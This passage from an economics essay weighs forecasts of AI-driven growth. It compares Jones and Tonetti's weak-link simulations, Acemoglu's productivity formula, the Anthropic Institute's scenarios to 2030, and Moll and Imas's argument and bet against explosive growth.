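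Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives great weight to METR's finding of no weak link that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence that nothing had stopped progress so far, but weaker evidence about the effects of the next large increase in AI labour, because a cheap complementary input barely affects output until it suddenly becomes scarce. In the network example, doubling everything else raised one input's cost share from 1 to 84 percent.

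### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to that month's Decrypt article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

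This is what we would expect if writing code is one of several complementary tasks. Even coding wasn't fully automated, since about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share of code that AI writes measures the automation of only one task, so it can approach 100 percent without much effect on an index of capabilities, which measures what the whole research process produces.

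The two companies' results are hard to compare. The assessments used different internal indexes, and METR is an outside organisation that had access to private data, whereas Google DeepMind assessed itself. Anthropic may also have used more capable AI in its research, or used AI for more of the work. METR's estimate of 1.4 with all developers' models included is closer to Google DeepMind's result than the headline figure of 2 is. A modest acceleration could also easily look like a steady trend over a year.

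In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The laboratory may have changed its view, or its progress may have sped up since October. But the two statements are also compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep the same pace. AI could supply all the extra effort, and so be a major factor in each new model, while the index stayed on its old trend.

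## Simulations of growth over the coming decades

Jones and Tonetti simulate growth from 2020 onward in a single model that includes the automation of both goods production and research. Their January 2026 draft suggested that AI would hardly raise incomes before 2060. The March draft added a case in which income becomes infinite before 2060. The figures below come from the March draft unless otherwise noted.

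### One turn of the loop

In the model's feedback loop, research improves machines, which increases automation and raises output. A fixed share of output pays for more research. All research adds to a single stock of ideas.

With Jones and Tonetti's numbers for US private business, the stock of ideas initially grows 1 percent a year. Each year, this makes machines 4.1 percent better and people 0.5 percent better, and machines take over about 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks. At σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds 2.4 percent to effective labour, as in the historical accounting. Adding the 0.5 percent improvement in people and subtracting 0.6 percent for the decline in Z gives growth in income per person of roughly 2 percent a year.

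Ideas quickly get harder to find in this model (λ is 1 and φ is −2), so research spending has to grow 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1 percent. Total output also grows about 3 percent a year, 2 points from income per person and 1 from population, which is just enough to sustain that spending growth. Anything that pushes output growth above 3 percent makes ideas, machines and automation all grow faster.

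Jones and Tonetti assume that the decline in Z gradually fades away, which has little to do with AI. That alone would eventually raise growth from 2 to about 2.6 percent, even if automation never sped up. In the private-business simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Jones and Tonetti attribute the acceleration to the feedback between ideas and automation, but the end of the unexplained decline in Z could account for much of it.

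### How σ and the automation rate determine Φ

Φ, the long-run percentage gain in output per person from 1 percent more research, depends on how much new ideas improve people and machines. When people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it,

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(e_\ell + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,e_k\right)$$

Here e_ℓ and e_k are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and s_K is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. In the private-business case, 1 percent more research eventually produces a third of a percent more ideas. One percent more ideas raises output per person by 0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13, or about 2.85 percent, including the effect of the extra machines people build. Φ is a third of that, or about 0.95.

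Neither σ nor the automation rate x appears in this formula, but both affect capital's share. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that shows them directly:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

The numerator is the growth in output per person that comes from people's improvement (h) and from crowding. The denominator is the growth of total output, and therefore of research spending. With h at 0.5 percent and output growth at 3 percent, the approximation gives:

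| σ | x = 0.85% | x = 1.7% (private business) | x = 4% (computer case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The threshold for explosive growth is Φ = 1. At that value, a constant population can sustain constant growth, but any population growth makes growth explosive.

When Φ is close to 1, small errors in it greatly change long-run growth. For private business, the approximation gives a Φ of 0.98, while the exact formula gives 0.95. With the population growing 1 percent a year, long-run growth is about 41 percent a year using the approximation and 19 percent using the exact formula. If x is instead 1.3 percent, the value that would remove the puzzling decline in Z, then Φ is 0.79 and long-run growth is 3.7 percent a year.

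These differences matter much less over the next few decades. When Φ is above 1, income becomes infinite after roughly 1/((Φ − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If Φ is 1.1 and growth starts at 2 percent, that takes about 500 years.

### Two calibrations

The private-business calibration assumes that AI continues the past pattern of automation. Income per person is 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060. In 2060 it is about 2.5 times its 2020 level, compared with 2.2 times under the old trend, a difference of 0.3 percentage points of growth a year on average.

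In the other calibration, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, or about 10 percent a year at first, and Φ is 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Under the rough formula, this would take only 23 years. It takes almost 40 in the simulation, a delay that Jones and Tonetti attribute to weak links.

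The simulation starts in 2020, but US income per person has grown far more slowly than 4 or 5 percent a year since then. "Before 2060" is therefore better read as "about 40 years after machines everywhere start improving this fast".

Jones and Tonetti overstate this case when they describe it as the whole economy growing like the computer industry, as does Jones when he calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere". The calibration uses only how much faster the industry's machines improve than its workers, 9.5 points a year. It leaves out the industry's baseline growth of up to 9 points, so the simulated economy starts at 4.2 percent growth, while TFP in the actual industry grew 12.8 percent a year. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but a machine that improves 10 percent a year takes about seven years to become twice as good.

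Jones and Tonetti call their two calibrations extremes and expect a mix of both. The slow calibration may well be near the bottom of the plausible range, though a lower automation rate would make it slower still. The fast calibration isn't an upper limit.

### Leaving 3 percent of tasks to people

Each calibration has a version in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. Starting from today's shares, unlimited machines would then raise income to about 18 times its current level, and any further rise would come from people becoming more productive.

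In the fast simulation, income in 2050 is about 13 times its 2020 level, so the ceiling starts to matter around then. Income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually collapses. In the slow simulation, income doesn't get that high until after 2100, so the long-run cases look alike for decades.

Under the model's equations, growth should end up near 0.2 percent a year, below the 0.5 percent given earlier. This is because slower output growth also slows research, and people improve more slowly when there are fewer new ideas.

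### How the results have changed

The numbers changed a good deal in under four months. The table compares the January and March drafts with the slides for Jones's 1 May talk.

| Simulation | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040, relative to trend | Later income, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, private business | 1.8% | 1.04 | 1.19 in 2060 |
| March, private business | 2.2% | 1.03 | 1.13 in 2060 |
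| May, private business | 2.3% | 1.04 | 1.15 in 2060 |
| March, computers | 9.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 in 2050 |
| May, computers | 13.0% | 3.2 | 23.5 in 2050 |

In January, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40, so growth eventually exploded even when people's share of tasks never reached zero. Lowering σ to 0.3 brought Φ below 1.

Income in 2060 is about 20 percent higher in the March draft than in the earlier version because trend growth rose from 1.4 to 2 percent a year, even though the gain over trend fell from 19 to 13 percent.

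In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti said that weak links would delay explosive growth by 75 years, which might give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI. The new computer calibration cuts that delay roughly in half. The choice of calibration therefore matters far more for this century than whether Φ is slightly above or below 1.

Jones doesn't explain in the slides why the May numbers differ from those in the March draft. The slow case barely changed, but in the fast case income in 2050 is more than three times as high as in March. When growth is accelerating this quickly, modest changes to the inputs have huge effects after 30 years, so any particular figure for 2050 deserves little weight.

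### Is a model of past automation the right model for AI?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way of measuring past automation but doubts that it will change optimists' minds about the future. Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The essay, published on 11 March, responds to the January draft, so it predates the computer calibration.

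Part of the complaint is about relying on past data at all. The private-business data end in 2023 and the computer-industry data in 2017, so they contain almost nothing about modern AI. Coey argues that the last three to five years should change our estimates of some parameters that the model treats as fixed, such as φ and λ. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ.

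A higher φ could matter a lot in the long run. Raising it from −2 to −1 increases Φ from 0.95 to 1.43 in the private-business case, enough for growth to explode. But by the rough formula, income would still take more than a century to become infinite if growth starts at 2 percent. Coey also suggests a higher λ, because AI could help researchers choose what to explore. Jones and Tonetti already set λ to 1, which assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work, so there isn't much room to raise it.

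A one-time jump in research productivity raises income much sooner. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti tried an increase of 25 percent, and income in 2040 was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent. They acknowledge that 25 percent is arbitrary. It doesn't seem large compared with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, but that estimate covers one company's work on AI, while the simulation assumes that all research becomes more productive. Unfortunately, the March draft omits this experiment, which seems closer to what AI optimists have in mind than faster-improving machines in general.

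Coey's objection about feedback within AI research is harder to answer by changing a parameter value. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better AI speeds up research only as it speeds up the whole economy, because one automation process covers both goods and ideas. But an AI company can use its models to build better ones long before the effects appear in GDP. METR's findings suggest that this was happening in 2026, while economy-wide productivity growth showed no break from recent levels. Davidson and colleagues' model includes this feedback through a network of research fields, and under some assumptions it produces explosive growth within years. Weak links would still affect whether those gains spread to construction or nursing.

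### Working around weak links

Coey also expects firms to aim research at whatever limits output most, whereas in the model new ideas improve all machines by the same percentage. Also in the model, people's productivity rises only slowly, and machines don't directly help them with the tasks they still do. Coey suggests that people and AI could do such tasks together. For example, a teacher with good AI tools might teach more children well, even if no machine could run the classroom alone.

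The result is sensitive to how much new ideas improve people's performance at their tasks. If 1 percent more ideas made people 0.65 percent better instead of 0.5 percent, Φ would pass 1. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 by introspection, so the data can't rule out 0.65. A change that small would have little effect before 2060, but if AI tools let people improve by 2 percent a year, growth would eventually be about 1.5 percentage points higher.

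One reason for caution is that firms have always had an incentive to work on their weak links, and past data already include the results. Research will do better than in the past only if AI makes weak links easier to fix, not just more profitable to fix.

Coey's remaining proposal is to add digital workers to the model as a third input, with their own investment and their own productivity in each task. Formally, they would be much like another kind of machine, since a digital worker that can do a human task automates it. The difference would be speed, because companies can copy software much faster than they can train people or build factories. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model. The March draft, released 18 days after the essay, doesn't discuss it, although the computer calibration addresses the worry that AI may improve faster than past machines.

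### If automation happens much sooner

Much faster growth doesn't require giving up weak links. Jones and Tonetti noted in January that if the 50 percent gain from unlimited cognitive work (at σ = 0.5) arrived over a decade, it would add around 5 percentage points a year to growth. (Compounding makes it closer to 4.)

The pace of automation matters just as much at σ = 0.3. Suppose AI and robots automate half of people's remaining tasks within ten years, about four times the current pace. With today's stock of machines, output would rise by only about a fifth, because the same machines would have to cover more tasks. But if machines also improve by 4.1 percent a year and people keep investing 20 percent of output, income per person rises about 2.4-fold over the decade, or roughly 9 percent a year. This assumes that tasks are alike and that displaced workers move freely into the remaining tasks.

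If machines took over everything, σ would stop mattering, because no human weak links would be left. Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023 imply that a fully automated economy would produce about 0.43 units of output a year per unit of capital, if machines did the new tasks as well as their current ones. The earlier formula for growth under full automation, g + sA − δ, then gives:

| Years after full automation | Machines improve 4.1% a year | Machines improve 10% a year |
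|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 12% | 28% |
| 20 | 19% | 68% |

If general-purpose robots do all economically important work by about 2030 and improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth would therefore reach nearly 30 percent by 2040, close to the forecast of at least 30 percent described earlier. So most of the gap between that forecast and Jones's 13 percent comes from the assumed date of full automation, and little from how tasks combine to produce output.

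The same assumption explains much of the difference between Jones and Tonetti's results and those of other models. Among works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth, they cite Epoch AI's GATE and a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think high confidence is justified. Jones and Tonetti's full-automation simulations reach that point only at the end.

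GATE ties automation to the computing power used for AI, which can grow far faster than a general stock of ideas that rises 1 percent a year. It also lets investment respond when returns are high, while Jones and Tonetti hold it at 20 percent of output. In the fully automated economy above, investing 40 percent instead would add almost 9 percentage points to growth from the start. This effect is easy to overlook because the debate is mostly about σ.

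Some people expect all this within a few years, but Jones argues that the last tasks take a long time to automate. Driverless cars finished a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later most cars still have human drivers. Jones also thinks that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and that a change can be enormous even if it takes 30 years instead of five.

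Driverless cars show that an impressive demonstration can come long before a finished product. They are weaker evidence about how long the next hard task will take, since engineers developed them mostly for one job. If what AI learns in one physical task carries over to others, many of the remaining tasks could be automated within a few years of one another. If it doesn't, each may take 20 years, though engineers can work on many of them at the same time.

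## Scenarios for the years to 2030

Over the next few years, growth depends mostly on how many tasks AI takes over and how much it saves on each. Economists disagree widely about both. Two papers from 2024 use the same formula for AI's effect on productivity, but one's estimate is ten times the other's.

### Acemoglu's formula

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI would raise TFP over ten years. The answer was 0.66 percent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into the formula and got 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

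| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, so σ doesn't appear in it, and the disagreement isn't about weak links. The biggest gap is in the first row, where Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated individual tasks and Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from one that rated the abilities jobs require. The second study didn't measure shares of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that this makes little difference.

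For the second row, both papers start from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would be worth its cost in 23 percent of suitable tasks at current prices. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. Their assumption seems closer to the truth. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient each year. Even if computing costs only halved each year, the share would reach about 80 percent within ten years, though computing is only part of what a firm spends on adopting AI.

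Acemoglu estimated the saving in labour costs by averaging results for analysts and customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment with programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66 percent is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may help less where decisions depend on context and nobody can measure success objectively.

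Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year using the low and high ends of each input. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD working paper that also models the links between industries, has main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points. Aghion and Bunel expect this boost to end once firms have adopted AI, although they think automating research could add a permanent one.

### The Anthropic Institute's model

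In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues built a model of the US economy up to 2030 that starts from nearly the same formula. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* identifies Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory as Anthropic economists. According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the slower simulations with Tonetti, has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June, on leave from Stanford. An AI company benefits if people believe that AI will transform the economy, but the paper prints all its inputs, and one of its scenarios has 12 percent unemployment, which is unlikely to promote AI.

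The model divides workers into two groups. AI affects only the tasks of those in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, who make up 62 percent of workers. The other group includes electricians and construction workers. The model sets σ at 0.5.

Korinek and colleagues count each performance of a task separately, because a firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it. In their worked example, AI can affect 30 percent of the work people do, and firms use it 40 percent of the time in that work. Each use lowers costs by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so TFP rises by

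$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$$

or about 3 percent. The exact solution, which includes the effect of complementary tasks, is 2.9 percent.

### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the same example, GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. Suppose a firm replaces $100 of labour with AI that costs $64, and the displaced worker finds a new job producing $100 of something else. Total output rises by $100, but $64 of that pays for more computers and other capital, so only $36 counts as TFP growth.

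In this scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, which adds about 5 percentage points to GDP. TFP adds about 3 points, and higher unemployment takes away about half a point.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital, which is what its owners earn from it. If the stock responds less than this, owners receive more of the gain and workers less.

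### The three scenarios

The worked example is the middle one of three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues don't attach probabilities to any of them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI in that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain from each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
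| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises 3.1 percent over six years, or about half a point a year, which is less than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate. Growth still reaches 5.4 percent because most of the gain comes near the end of the period and capital adds to it. The gain is more concentrated in the extreme scenario, where about half of the 32 percent comes in 2029 alone.

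AI takes over 9 percent of human work by 2030 in the substantial scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one. At the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for past automation, machines would take over about 10 percent in six years. The substantial scenario therefore adds roughly that much automation again to an economy already growing 2 percent a year, and the extreme scenario adds about three times as much.

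Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI. With these answers as inputs, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, which is the middle one. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it. These results are evidence about public expectations rather than about AI itself.

### How much the unautomated work matters

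Unautomated work limits the gain. If AI became free but did the same share of work as in the table, the model's TFP gain could not exceed about 16 percent in the substantial scenario or 49 percent in the extreme one. For a larger gain, AI would have to do a larger share of the work.

The economy is still well below the ceilings in 2030, so complementary tasks reduce the gain only a little. In the extreme scenario, TFP would rise by 15.5 percent if σ were 1, by 13 percent at σ = 0.5, and by 11 percent even at σ = 0. These figures exclude the small contribution from faster research.

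The GDP gain hardly depends on σ either. If displaced workers could change occupations without delay, the paper's equations would give a gain of 43 percent in the extreme scenario, compared with 40 percent at σ = 0 and 48 percent at σ = 0.9. Output grows even at σ = 0 because AI has freed more than a quarter of all labour for the remaining tasks. The scenario's actual gain is 32 percent because many displaced workers are unemployed or still in shrinking occupations.

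In Epoch AI's GATE model, too, complementary tasks don't rule out very fast growth for a few years. With the model's default settings, which correspond to a σ of about 0.6, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

With σ below 1, spending also shifts toward the remaining human work. In the substantial scenario, moving tasks to machines would by itself cut labour's share of income from 60 to about 56 percent. The shift in spending raises the share by roughly one point, but scarcer capital then reverses most of that gain. In the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34 percent higher than without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower.

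### Whether enough capital would be available

Capital looks like a bigger obstacle than σ. In the model, the capital stock is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so increasing it by 56 percent takes almost two years of GDP. Nearly all of that has to be added between mid-2026 and January 2030, which means investing more than half of GDP every year on top of normal investment. By comparison, the five largest US technology firms are forecast to have capital spending equal to about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2026.

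Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. Chips also wear out quickly, so each dollar's worth has to earn more per year, and the economy would need fewer dollars' worth to do the same work. Even if all the extra capital rented for 30 percent of its value a year instead of the model's 11.5 percent, the additional investment would be more than a fifth of GDP a year. The assumption about capital supply seems to be the weakest part of the extreme scenario.

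In the paper's test with capital a third as responsive, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI. With no extra capital, the same equations give a gain of only about 5 percent, even with full employment. Firms would leave some tasks to people because machines would be too expensive.

### Why faster research adds little

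Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In the model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so if GDP is 5 percent higher, research spending is too. That raises annual TFP growth from 1 percent to at most 1.05 percent. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up about a third higher. Holding it there would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but that would take decades.

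The effect is small partly because new ideas in the model make people more productive but don't make AI better or automate any tasks. Korinek and colleagues instead include any gains from AI improving itself in the productivity gain they assume for each use of AI. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, the extreme scenario would probably need self-improving AI. Faster research may therefore matter a great deal in that scenario, but its effect would be an assumption of the model rather than a result. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

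The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It excludes further improvement in machines people already used before 2024, the main source of past TFP growth in Jones and Tonetti's accounts. Both omissions make its projected growth too low. The model also ignores recessions and weak consumer demand, which could make actual growth lower than projected. In the Bennett School of Public Policy post, Coyle objects that studies of this kind seldom ask what people would use the higher productivity for.

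Anthropic also lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

### The argument against double-digit growth

Ben Moll, one of those reviewers, and Alex Imas argue that growth of 10 percent or more is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. Still, they write that the predicted explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour.

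Their objection is that such models need several things to be true at once:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
- Somebody can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Each added condition makes a forecast less likely, but these conditions are probably related, because AI that can automate research could also speed up automation elsewhere. A short burst of growth also does not require all of them. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with no automation of physical work and almost no direct contribution from research. Over 10 or 15 years, both would matter much more.

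Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent. This is a good check on careless forecasts, because a rate like 15 percent sounds less extraordinary than it is. But it only helps if people have better intuitions about income levels than about growth rates, and hardly anyone has lived through a tenfold rise in income in 15 years.

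Moll has also bet against explosive growth, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll loses if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and three other people made similar bets at the same odds, bringing the total to $300,000.

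The odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth, so presumably Moll thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher. The extreme scenario would just about win MacAskill the bet. Growth of 12 percent would contradict Moll and Imas's argument but would not win him the bet. Their figure of 4 to 5 percent is close to the growth rate in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

### Productivity data so far

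Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effect on aggregate US productivity still appeared small in mid-2026. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but most of the rise came before generative AI was widely used. Although adoption was growing rapidly, most firms used AI lightly or not at all. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues use.

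The formula predicts a small effect at this level of use. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With their range of savings, AI would have raised TFP by a total of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024. That is at most about 0.15 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

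All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures, so the data can't yet show which is closest to the truth. By January 2028, AI would be doing 2.2 percent of human work in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues think the path may become clear within a year or two, although Axios notes that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.
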